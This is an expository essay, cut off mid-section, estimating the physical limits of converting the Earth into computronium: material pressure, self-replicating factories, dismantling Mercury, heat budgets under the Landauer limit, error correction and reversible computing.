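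None of this matters much for one Earth mass, which was already under the limit. A more important constraint is that working machinery fails at much lower pressures than a crystal does. Freitas's 100,000 atmospheres is about 10^10 pascals, one-sixteenth of Sandberg's figure. For a fixed mass, the central pressure falls with the fourth power of the radius, so keeping an Earth mass below 10^10 pascals means spreading it out to a radius of about 13,000 kilometres, twice the present one, with an average density about two-thirds that of water. Alternatively, a rigid frame could shelter delicate parts in cavities, and solid-state parts without gaps or moving pieces might tolerate far more pressure than nanorobots.

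Sandberg also describes ways to hold up bodies too large to support themselves, which he calls "Rube Goldberg solutions". A body could spin. It could also carry an electric charge so that its parts repel each other, but it would then attract opposite charges from the solar wind. Streams of magnetic pellets could push the outer layers upward as the pellets change direction, but they would lose energy at each turn.

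### Machines that copy themselves

Proposals for work on this scale rely on machines that copy themselves. *Terraforming Mars and Venus Using Machine Self-Replicating Systems (SRS)* summarises a NASA design for a self-replicating lunar factory that has a mass of 100 tons, uses a megawatt of power and copies itself in a year. If the number of factories doubled every year, starting from one, they would outweigh the Earth after 66 years. But the sunlight reaching the Earth can power only about 1.7 × 10^11 factories, and they would reach that number in the thirty-eighth year. From then on they could convert only a fixed amount of material each year, so converting the rest of the planet would take 350 million years.

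Builders who want to finish quickly therefore need sunlight that would otherwise miss the planet. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The swarm would power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Mercury's binding energy is 1.80 × 10^30 joules, less than a hundredth of the Earth's.

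Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They assume that a third of the sunlight collected reaches the planet as usable energy, and that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material while the rest goes into processing or is lost. They also assume that half the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and that making the collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

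On these assumptions, the collector area grows extremely fast. A square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9 × 10^9 watts, of which 3 × 10^8 watts go to lifting material off the planet. At nine megajoules per kilogram, that lifts about 34 kilograms per second, half of it usable. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre, so in five years each square kilometre provides enough material for nearly 700 more. Six of these five-year rounds multiply the original area by about 10^17, more than enough to surround the Sun. In their own simulation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. They argue that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works.

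By the end of Mercury's disassembly, a large part of the Sun's output is going to a planet smaller than some moons. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the core during the work, but do not calculate how hot the launching equipment would get. The blogger thequantummilkman does so in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and finds that if Mercury received all the Sun's power as heat, its surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant solid the post considers, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 kelvin.

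The post assumes that launching wastes one joule for every joule used to lift material. On that basis, dismantling Mercury would take about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 kelvin (around the melting point of its rock and iron) and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 kelvin. Armstrong and Sandberg assume lower efficiencies, which could make these times up to nine times longer. Exponential growth could let a civilisation gather that much power quickly, but it would not increase how much power Mercury can absorb at a given surface temperature.

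Lighter collectors would need less of Mercury, and asteroids could supply some of the material. Either change could make the swarm workable as a power station, but wouldn't help with converting the Earth, because the builders want the planet's own mass. A complete swarm with Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies could supply the energy to lift the Earth apart in about seven months. But if the nine-tenths of the delivered power that didn't go into lifting became heat on the Earth, the surface would have to be at about 45,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Launchers that wasted only one joule for every hundred joules of lift would cut the 240,000 years at 1,000 kelvin to about 2,400. Armstrong and Sandberg note that coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic coils, could in theory be almost perfectly efficient if they used superconductors. Known superconductors work only when very cold, so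 they would need heavy protection on a planet at 1,000 kelvin.

Freitas examines whether runaway self-replicating nanorobots could consume all life on Earth. He estimates that a simple replicator might contain 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If doubling time were the only limit on growth, its descendants would outweigh the planet in under four hours.

In his analysis, waste heat slows the replicators down. He assumes that they use 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram and that the planet can lose the heat only by radiating it from its surface. Replicators that warmed the Earth by no more than about 4 degrees Celsius would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Going faster would make the planet hotter and the replicators easier to detect.

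Rock would be slower to convert because it contains little usable energy. Most of it has already combined with oxygen, and natural radioactivity supplies at most about 3 × 10^-7 watts per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs typically need at least 10^5. Freitas calculates that solar-powered replicators covering all the Earth's land could convert 6 × 10^7 kilograms of rock per second. At that rate, converting the top centimetre would take 2.6 years, and converting the whole Earth would take about 3 billion years.

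McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, found gaps in the waste-heat argument. Replicators could carry heat away from where they were feeding. They could also convert a tenth of the local biomass and store the rest for later, and so destroy life about ten times as fast as Freitas calculated. These are good objections to a limit on how fast replicators could destroy life, but neither method would do much to speed up the conversion of a planet. Heat moved elsewhere on Earth still has to leave through the surface, and the stored material still has to be converted. For planetary conversion, the weaker assumption is the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, since chemistry a thousand times more efficient would release a thousandth of the heat.

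### One ball or a swarm

Builders who took the Earth apart could leave its material spread out as a swarm around the Sun. Spread evenly over a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, the Earth's mass would come to about 21 kilograms per square metre, a layer roughly 5 millimetres thick. A swarm of that size could catch nearly all the Sun's output, and in about a week it would collect as much energy as was used to take the Earth apart.

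A swarm would also avoid the pressure limit. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that its separate pieces are not under large internal forces, so they can be light and made of conventional materials. The pieces would need steering to avoid collisions, and some would shade others, but so much sunlight is available that a swarm could waste some. Its main disadvantage as a computer is that signals would take many minutes to travel between distant parts.

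A compact cloud would shorten the delay. If the pieces orbited one another in a cloud ten times as wide as the Earth, light could cross it in 0.42 seconds, and the cloud could catch up to a hundred times as much sunlight as the planet does. But forming the cloud would take about 95 per cent of the energy needed to scatter the Earth completely, and the crowded orbits would make collisions much harder to avoid.

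Builders who can take the planet apart have little reason to keep it whole if their goal is throughput. A solid planet still suits work whose distant parts must exchange results many times a second, but it has to run on the sunlight that falls on it unless power comes from elsewhere.

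## Heat as the limit on a planet-sized computer

The molecular estimate of 10^64 switchings per second left out heat. An ordinary computer turns all the energy it uses into heat, and a planet-sized one would have to shed that heat through its surface. Each square metre of the Earth's surface would have to release the heat from about two million cubic metres of planet. If every switching erases a bit, this limits the planet to about 10^38 switchings per second at room temperature, so almost all of its atoms must be idle at any moment.

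### What it costs to erase a bit

Landauer, the physicist who joked about napkins, argued in 1961 that discarding information must release heat. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Its entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the cell to 0 leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means they receive heat of at least

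E = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. It applies to any step whose input cannot be worked out from its output, such as an AND gate, which gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs. Computing without erasing bits can avoid this minimum, but present-day chips discard bits at almost every step.

Nobody could test the limit for half a century, because the heat involved is so small. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the first test, which their group in Lyon published in 2012. A laser beam switching 10,000 times a second between two spots a micrometre apart created two traps for a silica bead in water. The bead's position in the left or right trap stood for 0 or 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the bead could cross between the traps, moved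 the water so that it dragged the bead to the left, and turned the laser up again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path. Slower erasures released less heat, and extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. But the bead ended up in the wrong trap in some runs, and the group left those runs out of the average.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed that weakness with a higher barrier and added a control. They held a particle 200 nanometres wide with electric forces that a computer updated every hundredth of a second. Full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. When they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way without pushing the particle to either side, the work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control matters more than the extra precision because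 it links the work to the loss of information rather than to the handling of the particle.

Tests on more practical hardware also support the limit. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a result within two standard deviations of it, and *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) confirms a quantum version with one trapped ion. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026), a feedback circuit first cooled the memory, and erasing a bit then released only 78 per cent of the expected heat. This appears to be below the limit, but the measured heat did not include the energy the circuit used. When the feedback was set to warm the memory instead, erasure released 120 per cent of the expected heat.

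All these devices approach the limit only when they work slowly. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used as the memory a tiny cantilever that vibrates about a thousand times a second. Earlier work on the same device had come within 1 per cent of kT ln 2 by taking about a hundred times as long as the cantilever needs to settle. The excess over kT ln 2 was inversely proportional to the time allowed. When erasure took less time than settling, the memory could not pass its heat to the surrounding air. Squeezing two possible states into one then doubled its temperature, and the minimum work for that step rose from 0.69 kT to kT. Controls designed by machine learning cut the total work of fast erasure to about a quarter of that of a simple procedure.

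### A chip beside the limit

Current chips are far from these figures. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site full of its 2026 Rubin chips at 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10^-14 joules each. That is 25 million times the Landauer limit, though this comparison slightly overstates the gap because each operation switches many gates. A 16-bit operation takes about nine times as much energy. These are peak ratings, and in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates about 10^-12 joules per operation in real use, after allowing for memory access, cooling and idle time.

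Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much more efficient this kind of chip could become. An energy barrier of only kT ln 2 would not hold a bit for long, because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. They estimate that reliable storage needs a barrier 10 to 100 times as high, and a conventional chip loses that energy as heat each time it switches. The chip also has to charge the wires between transistors, which probably takes more energy than the switching itself in modern chips. Their central estimate for the best possible chip is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. That is more than 300 times the Rubin rating, but each operation would still use about 70,000 times the Landauer limit.

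### The Earth's heat budget

A warm black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. If a ball of radius R produces P watts in every cubic metre, it reaches a steady temperature when the heat produced equals the heat radiated:

(4/3)πR³P = 4πR²σT⁴

Solving for R gives the largest ball that stays at temperature T:

R = 3σT⁴/P

If something carries the heat from the interior to the surface, doubling the planet's radius halves the heat that each cubic metre can produce. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) similarly argues that, with any cooling technology that can carry only a limited number of watts through each square metre, a machine's surface area limits its irreversible computing, while the quantum limits on its speed grow with its volume.

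Dividing the 2.3 × 10^17 watts that the Earth's surface can shed at 300 kelvin by kT ln 2 gives about 8 × 10^37 bit erasures per second. For any radius and temperature, the count is

N = 4πσR²T³/(k ln 2)

The maximum rate at which a planet-sized computer can erase bits depends on its radius R and its surface temperature T. The rate grows as R² because the surface area that radiates heat does. The heat radiated grows as T⁴, but the minimum energy needed to erase each bit grows in proportion to T, so the rate grows as T³.

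| Surface temperature | Heat radiated by an Earth-sized body | Heat allowed per cubic metre | Bit erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | 2.3 × 10^9 W | 2 × 10^-12 W | 8 × 10^31 |
| 300 K | 2.3 × 10^17 W | 2 × 10^-4 W | 8 × 10^37 |
| 1,000 K | 2.9 × 10^19 W | 0.027 W | 3 × 10^39 |
| 3,600 K | 4.9 × 10^21 W | 4.5 W | 1.4 × 10^41 |

Wright (2023) found in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a perfect machine could do slightly better. Thermal radiation carries away 4/3 as much entropy as dividing its energy by T implies, because some of the heat can leave at an effective temperature below that of the surface. This raises the Earth's figure at 300 kelvin to about 1.1 × 10^38, a small correction compared with the other uncertainties.

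A planet-sized computer would have far more matter than it could use, because it could not shed enough heat. If it held 10^49 bits, it could erase each one only about once every 3,900 years at 300 kelvin. With present-day chips at their peak rating, it could perform 3 × 10^30 four-bit operations per second within the same heat limit. A human brain produces about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, 66 million times what the planet can shed at 300 kelvin. If the whole Earth produced that much heat per cubic metre, its surface would have to be at about 27,000 kelvin, nearly five times as hot as the Sun's.

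### How large a hot computer can be

Sandberg's essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* takes 3,600 kelvin as the temperature at which molecular matter melts. This gives a maximum radius of about 29,000 kilometres divided by P, where P is the heat output in watts per cubic metre. A solid block of chips producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre could be only 29 centimetres in radius. Material with the heat output of a brain could reach 2 kilometres, and a design using quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons, could reach 470 metres. All three sizes are generous, since brains and chips stop working well below 3,600 kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the maximum radius for the brain-like material falls to 10 centimetres, about the size of a head.

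A planet-sized computer can produce only a few watts of heat per cubic metre, even at 3,600 kelvin. Sandberg's essay gives erasure rates for such a body that are about 2.3 times too high, apparently because he used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. More seriously, he allows a planet at 3 kelvin the same few watts per cubic metre, although an Earth-sized body that cold could radiate only 2 × 10^-12 watts per cubic metre.

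### Carrying the heat out

The surface can radiate only the heat that reaches it. Rock conducts heat so poorly that a planet-sized computer would need coolant, and the pipes take up room. Sandberg models this by building the ball outward from the centre. Each new layer must leave enough space for pipes to carry out all the heat from the layers inside it. If V is the volume of working computronium within radius R, and each square metre of pipe carries X watts, then

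dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X

The first term is the area of the new layer, and the second is the part of it that pipes take up. In a large, hot ball, pipes take up most of the new layer. The volume of computronium then grows only as R², so its share of the ball's volume falls as 1/R.

Sandberg applies this to quantum-dot logic in a ball of one kilometre radius, with X at 100,000 watts per square metre. He gives 7.7 million cubic metres of computronium, but his formula gives about 20 million, or 0.5 per cent of the ball. Cutting the heat per cubic metre to a thousandth raises computronium's share to 86 per cent. In an Earth with a bare surface at 300 kelvin, pipes would fill only about 0.3 per cent of the volume, because the surface can shed little heat and the pipes would therefore have little to carry.

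Bradbury argued that a mostly solid planetary computer would spend most of its energy pumping coolant. That depends on how fast the coolant flows. If a fluid with the properties of water ran from the centre to the surface and back through pipes a metre wide, warming by 50 degrees on the way, friction at one metre per second would produce about a third as much heat as the fluid carried. At two metres per second, it would produce more than the fluid carried. At ten centimetres per second, it would produce less than 1 per cent as much, and each square metre of pipe would still carry 200 times as much heat as Sandberg assumed. The fluid would take two years to come up from the centre, but this would not matter in a machine that runs steadily. Finding a suitable fluid is harder, because water at room temperature freezes under about 10,000 atmospheres, a pressure the Earth reaches some 35 kilometres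 down.

### Running hot or running cold

For a computer of fixed size, such as one the size of Earth, the maximum number of erasures per second rises as T³, where T is the surface temperature. Going from 300 to 1,000 kelvin multiplies it by 37 but takes 123 times as much power. The gain looks much larger in Sandberg's essay because the machine there can grow. At a fixed heat output per cubic metre, its maximum radius rises as T⁴, so the total amount of computing rises as T¹².

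The parts may not survive the heat. In his earlier review, Sandberg cites simulations in which molecule-sized gears begin to fail between 600 and 1,000 kelvin. At 2,000 kelvin, Freitas's limit for nanorobots, the Earth could erase 2.4 × 10^40 bits per second if its memory were stable at that temperature.

Running the computer colder reduces the number of bits it can erase per second. At 3 kelvin, each erasure takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300, but the surface radiates only a hundred-millionth as much heat, so the planet erases a million times fewer bits per second. The actual rate would be even lower, because space is at 2.7 kelvin and returns most of the heat. A refrigerator does not help, because moving heat from a cold computer to a warm radiator takes work, which also becomes heat. Even a perfect refrigerator releases kT ln 2 per erased bit, where T is the temperature of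 the radiator.

A civilisation that wanted results this century would choose a hot planet, but a cold one makes sense for an owner with a fixed store of energy and plenty of time. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that old civilisations might be lying dormant for this reason. The universe is cooling as it expands, and by waiting until it reaches its final temperature, they could do about 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy.

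### More surface

Sandberg's review proposes a ring of radiator sails in geostationary orbit, connected to the ground by pipes. The sails would need to shed 2.9 × 10^19 watts at 300 kelvin, as much as the bare planet sheds at 1,000 kelvin. Since a thin sail radiates from both sides, this would take a sail area 62 times that of the Earth's surface, equal to a flat disc 100,000 kilometres in radius. The computer could then erase 10^40 bits per second, more than three times as many as the bare hot planet with the same power, and its parts could stay at room temperature. At Sandberg's pipe capacity, coolant would fill about half the planet's volume, though the slow, water-like flow would need well under 1 per cent.

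With a fixed power supply, enlarging the radiators gives quickly diminishing returns. Spreading the same heat over 16 times the area halves the surface's absolute temperature, which only doubles the number of erasures. Wright's earlier paper *Dyson Spheres* (2020) reaches this conclusion for collectors around a star. In the 2023 paper, Wright also finds little or no benefit in nesting one shell inside another, as in Bradbury's Matrioshka brain. A single shell the size of the outermost one would do about as much computing, even though the outer shells of a nest get more computing from the waste heat.

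Breaking the planet up would add far more surface than any sail. If the Earth became a swarm of balls 10 centimetres in radius, spaced widely enough not to warm one another, each could give off as much heat per cubic metre as a brain while staying at 300 kelvin. Together they would give off 1.5 × 10^25 watts and could erase 5 × 10^45 bits per second, 66 million times as many as the intact planet could. They would need 4 per cent of the Sun's output, so they would have to spread around the Earth's whole orbit, which would cause long signal delays.

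### Errors also make heat

Even a computer designed to erase nothing would have to correct its errors. Correction is irreversible because it turns many possible wrong states into one right state. Sandberg and colleagues note that a machine can delay the erasure by moving an error into a spare bit, but it must reset the spare before using it again. Each correction therefore eventually releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

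Thermal motion causes errors when a random jolt carries a bit over the energy barrier that holds it in place. For a barrier of height E, the chance of this per jolt is about e^(−E/kT). Sandberg's review uses this expression to limit the size of a computer that spends energy only on correcting errors, but treats it as the number of failures per second. Atoms in a solid vibrate roughly 10^13 times a second, and each vibration is another chance to fail, so his size limit is too high.

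With that rate, the number of thermal errors on a planet of 10^49 bits depends strongly on temperature. If a strong chemical bond of 6 × 10^-19 joules protects each bit, the entire planet would suffer about one error every eight seconds at 300 kelvin. At 1,000 kelvin, it would suffer about 10^43 per second, and correcting them would produce thousands of times more heat than its surface could radiate. The limit is a little over 800 kelvin, where correcting errors would produce all the heat the surface could radiate. The height of the energy barrier protecting each bit matters just as much. At 300 kelvin, it must be at least 2.3 × 10^-19 joules, so the 10^-19 joules in Sandberg's worked example would not be enough for a planet with this much memory. A hot planet could reduce the heat from error correction by storing fewer bits.

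Cooling does not remove every error. A bit can tunnel through its barrier, a quantum effect that does not depend on heat but can be countered by storing the bit in something larger or heavier. Radiation also causes errors. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) explains that neutrons cause most of these on the ground, while protons strike directly in space. One particle can flip several neighbouring bits at once, which may defeat codes designed to repair single errors. *Neutron induced strike* (2016) quotes an average of 1.5 × 10^-12 upsets per bit per hour, mostly from neutrons that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere.

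If all 10^49 bits failed at that rate, correcting them would release at least 1.2 × 10^13 watts at 300 kelvin, about one part in 20,000 of the planet's budget. Correcting errors from cosmic rays would probably release much less heat, because a few metres of rock stop most of the neutrons and very little of the planet is that close to the surface. However, molecular bits may be more fragile than the memory chips on which the rate is based, and traces of radioactive elements would cause errors at any depth. Keeping uranium, thorium and potassium away from the computers could reduce those errors.

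*Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) calculates that a memory as reliable as an ordinary computer's must dissipate 66 kT per erasure, 95 times the Landauer limit. An Earth radiating at 300 kelvin could then perform only about 9 × 10^35 erasures per second. This figure applies when the control sequence is the same forwards and backwards in time. The bead and cantilever experiments came closer to the limit by using asymmetric sequences, so a good design could avoid much of the extra heat.

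### Supplying the power

A planet can use no more power than it can shed as heat. At room temperature, the Earth could shed about as much power as it receives from the Sun. The 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight it intercepts would keep a black ball of its size at 278 kelvin. But sunlight that solar panels fail to convert into electricity also heats the planet. If the panels convert a quarter of it, three-quarters of the heat the planet can shed comes from sunlight that never powers a processor. Heat from the Earth's interior could not replace sunlight, because it amounts to only one part in 5,000 of the heat the planet can shed.

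Collectors in space could beam power to the planet as microwaves or laser light, so that their own waste heat stays in space. Sandberg suggests this for shells around a star that send concentrated energy to computers elsewhere. Running the Earth at 1,000 kelvin would require beams that deliver 167 times the power it receives in sunlight. With no losses, that takes a collecting disc 82,000 kilometres in radius at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The radius doubles if the collectors and beams deliver only a quarter of the energy. Any power lost in the receivers becomes heat that the planet must also radiate, which leaves less for computing.

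With fusion, the planet would not need starlight for power. The oceans hold about 5 × 10^16 kilograms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen and the easiest natural fuel to fuse. Fusing all of it would supply the 300-kelvin budget for about two million years, or the 1,000-kelvin budget for about 18,000. Sandberg suggests taking more hydrogen and helium from the gas giants. Reactors on the planet, like solar panels there, would produce waste heat that has to leave through the same surface as the computer's heat, so the builders would do better to put the reactors in orbit and beam the electricity down. The review also mentions small artificial black holes, which would turn matter that fell into them into radiation. One of these could supply the 300-kelvin budget from 2.6 kilograms of matter per second, if the builders could make it, feed it and capture the radiation.

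### Mostly memory

Sandberg concludes that planet-sized systems "will either be reversible computing, or mostly passive storage". He thinks that processors are naturally hot and small, and that asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build. His quantum-dot example shows why he makes an exception for reversible designs. Running such a design at 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat per cubic metre to a thousandth. A spherical computer can then be a thousand times wider and do 32 million times as much computing, even though each part works more slowly. To fill the Earth at 300 kelvin, the quantum-dot logic would have to run at about 1/17,000 of full speed.

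The numbers support him for conventional processors. Memory that nobody is changing needs power only to correct errors, which are rare behind strong barriers at room temperature. Heat limits processors much more. The Earth's heat budget at 300 kelvin would support about 1.2 × 10^16 human brains at 20 watts each, more than a million for every person alive. Packed together, they would form a layer 3 centimetres thick over the planet's surface. Everything below that layer could be storage, but overwriting any of it would use part of the same heat budget.

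## Reversible computing and what it costs

At 300 kelvin, an Earth-sized computer can shed enough heat for about 8 × 10^37 bit erasures per second. A reversible computer avoids this restriction because each of its steps can be undone, so it loses no information and the Landauer limit sets no minimum on its heat. In theory, this could raise the planet's throughput several billion times. But nearly all of that gain requires processors to work alone, and the parts of a mind have to exchange results.

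### A gate that keeps its inputs

The Toffoli gate, named after the co-designer of CAM-8, does the work of an AND gate without discarding any information. It takes in three bits and gives out three. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips if both of the others are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two:

| Bits in | Bits out |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
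| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Each output of a Toffoli gate has only one possible input, and applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. Toffoli gates are enough to build any logic circuit if the designer supplies some extra bits fixed at 0 or 1.

Ordinary addition turns 3 and 4 into 7, which could also have come from 5 and 2. A reversible program turns the pair (3, 4) into (7, 4), and the same program run backwards does subtraction.

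*On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (Earley, 2021) recounts that Landauer had already described such a gate in 1961 but did not think it would help. A computer that never discards anything fills its memory with leftover data, and erasing that data would release the heat it had avoided releasing earlier.

### Compute, copy, run backwards

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how a computer could run a program without erasing information. His machine runs an ordinary program forwards and records in a history whatever each step would have discarded. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which is reversible because it overwrites nothing. Finally it runs the program backwards, using up the history step by step until only the original input and the copied answer remain.

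*Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (Vitányi, 2005) explains that making a program reversible by recording its history increases the running time only by a constant factor, roughly two, but requires new memory for every step. A program that takes a trillion steps in a billion bits of memory would need about a trillion entries of history.

Bennett's second method, from 1989, saves memory by repeating work. It divides the program into segments and stores a checkpoint, a full copy of the machine's state, at the end of a segment. To get through two segments, the machine runs the first, then the second, then the first again in reverse to clear its checkpoint, for a total of three runs. Used recursively, this procedure takes the machine through 2^n segments in 3^n runs, with only n + 1 checkpoints in memory. A program of about a million segments (n = 20) would need 21 checkpoints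 but about 3,300 times as many runs as running each segment once.

No scheme that works by placing and clearing checkpoints can use substantially fewer of them. Variants of the method bring the running time closer to that of the original program but use more memory. A quite different method needs hardly any extra memory but takes exponentially longer. A machine can also erase some checkpoints irreversibly, and each time it doubles the number it erases, it needs to store about one fewer.

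These overheads apply to ordinary programs converted mechanically. A program designed to be reversible can have much less overhead, especially if it simulates physics, whose laws also run in both directions. Vitányi calls writing such programs by hand unnatural and difficult. Earley, who has designed a reversible programming language, thinks programmers can become as good at reversible programming as at ordinary programming. The dispute matters less for a planet-sized computer than for a laptop, because the planet could tolerate losing a factor of 3,300.

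Even a reversible planetary mind could not avoid erasure for ever. Its inputs and answers would pile up, and if it kept taking in new information, it would eventually have to forget some of it. It could compress its memories first to reduce the number of bits it had to erase. According to Vitányi, the minimum number of bits a machine must erase to get rid of a record is about the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. Forgetting a million zeros therefore requires erasing very few bits, while forgetting a million random digits requires erasing many. But finding the shortest program can take time exponential in the length of the record.

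### Between area and volume

Real reversible parts still lose energy to something like friction. In the known designs, the heat per operation is proportional to the speed, so a part that runs at half speed releases half as much heat per operation and a quarter as much per second. Sandberg could therefore fill a planet-sized design with quantum-dot logic by running the logic more slowly.

Suppose a computer has N parts, each performing f operations per second and releasing cf joules per operation, where c depends on the technology. The total heat is Ncf² watts. If the surface has area A and can shed φ watts per square metre, then

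f = √(φA/cN)

and the throughput is

Nf = √(φAN/c)

The number of parts grows with the volume V, so throughput grows as √(AV), where A is the surface area, or as R^(5/2) for a ball of radius R. Michael Frank, who helped build some of the first reversible processors, found this scaling for slow reversible machines in the 1990s. Earley's three-part *Engines of Parsimony* argues that no computer, classical or quantum, can scale better than this if it must remove its own heat.

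In a classical machine made of molecules, random thermal motion pushes each processor back and forth between its computing steps, and a supply of energy makes forward steps slightly more common. The bias b is the fraction of steps going forwards minus the fraction going backwards. Progress is proportional to b, but heat is proportional to b², so a machine that can give off only so much heat makes the most progress with a weak bias spread evenly over as many processors as will fit. The same law applies to quantum computers, but for a different reason. Heat disturbs them, so they must keep checking for errors, and the available energy limits how fast they can check.

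Growing a ball of computronium from a radius of 1 centimetre to that of the Earth multiplies the radius by 6.4 × 10^8:

| | Grows as | Factor from 1 cm to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible throughput | R² | 4 × 10^17 |
| Reversible throughput | R^(5/2) | 1 × 10^22 |
| Volume | R³ | 3 × 10^26 |

The reversible machine's advantage therefore grows 25,000-fold. Each cubic centimetre of it still does only 1/25,000 as much computing per second as it did in the small ball, compared with 1/640,000,000 for the irreversible machine.

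These are ratios, and an actual rate depends on the hardware. Drexler's figures for his sliding-rod logic, run reversibly, give about 2 × 10^-22 joules per operation when each operation takes a nanosecond. An Earth made of such switches, at a thousand atoms each, would have 10^47 of them. At that speed they would release 2 × 10^34 watts, but the surface can shed only 2.3 × 10^17 watts at 300 kelvin. To stay within that limit, each switch would have to slow to about three operations per second. The planet would still perform 3 × 10^47 operations per second, about four billion times the number of bits it could erase in that time.

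If the Earth's shortage of carbon cut the number of switches to a hundredth, each could run ten times as fast on the same heat budget, so throughput would fall only to a tenth. The estimate also relies on a more doubtful assumption, that friction keeps falling in proportion to speed from a billion operations per second down to three.

### Why the whole volume is out of reach

Throughput would grow with the full volume if the parts had no friction. Toffoli and Edward Fredkin designed a theoretical computer of this kind, made of perfectly hard billiard balls on a frictionless table. A ball stands for 1 and its absence for 0, and collisions between balls perform the logic operations. Once set moving, the computer would need no more energy.

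Bennett showed that even with perfect balls and a perfect table, the shifting gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the motion of a billiard-ball computer within a few hundred collisions. The machine could correct the errors, but correcting them erases information, which produces heat, so the computer would again be limited by how much heat its surface can shed.

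Heat can disturb even a computer made of superconductors, which carry current without resistance because many of their particles share the lowest energy state. A quantum system that stays in its lowest state does not change, so a computer has to use higher energy states as well, and heat can disturb it when it does. Only a machine at absolute zero would avoid this, and no machine can be cooled that far.

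Faults inside the computer can also break the R^(5/2) law. Radioactive decay and thermal damage cause faults throughout the volume, but the heat from repairs has to leave through the surface. *Engines of Parsimony* concludes that above some size, which depends on the fault rate, repairs use up the heat budget and throughput again grows only with area.

On the planet of sliding rods, each operation would release about 7 × 10^-31 joules, so erasing a single bit would release as much heat as four billion operations. If all the heat the planet could release came from correcting errors, each switch could fail no more than about once in 40 years. Memory chips at ground level do far better, with about one error per bit every 76 million years. But that rate is for stored bits, and nobody has measured the error rate of a molecular switch that moves three times a second with almost no energy driving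 it forward.

### Reversible chips so far

An ordinary chip throws away the electrical energy stored on a wire each time the wire changes from 1 to 0. An adiabatic chip charges and discharges its wires gradually and returns most of that energy to the power supply. It loses less energy when it runs more slowly.

Earley describes three reversible processors that Frank, Carlin Vieri and their colleagues built between 1996 and 1999. The first, Tick, had reversible instructions but did not recover energy. The second, FlatTop, recovered energy and ran a cellular automaton that Margolus had devised to imitate the billiard-ball computer. The last, Pendulum, was a complete 12-bit processor.

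Commercial work came much later. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing reported that its test chip, Ice River, had recovered some of the energy used by its circuits, for a net saving of less than a factor of two. Any net saving is progress, because the recovery circuitry also uses energy, and a badly designed system can lose more than it gains. But the sliding-rod Earth would need to release about 10^17 times less heat per operation than NVIDIA's 2026 chips.

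Adiabatic switching saves energy by computing more slowly. Vitányi raises the objection that people want low-energy computers in order to compute faster. This objection is strong for someone waiting at a desk, but weaker for a planet-sized computer, where the heat limit would otherwise leave almost all of the matter idle. Even a switch that moves only three times a second does more computing than an idle one.

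### Two wagons at a crossing

The discussion so far has covered processors that work independently. A mind's processors must combine their results, and better hardware does not eliminate the overhead of doing so.

The second part of *Engines of Parsimony* uses two wagons on crossing railway tracks to explain the problem. Each wagon opens a barrier at the crossing for the other, so they can pass only if both are there at once. Each wagon represents a processor, its position on the track is its progress through its program, and the crossing is the point where the two processors must agree on a joint state. The wagons jitter back and forth with a slight forward bias b, so the first to arrive will almost certainly roll back before the other gets there.

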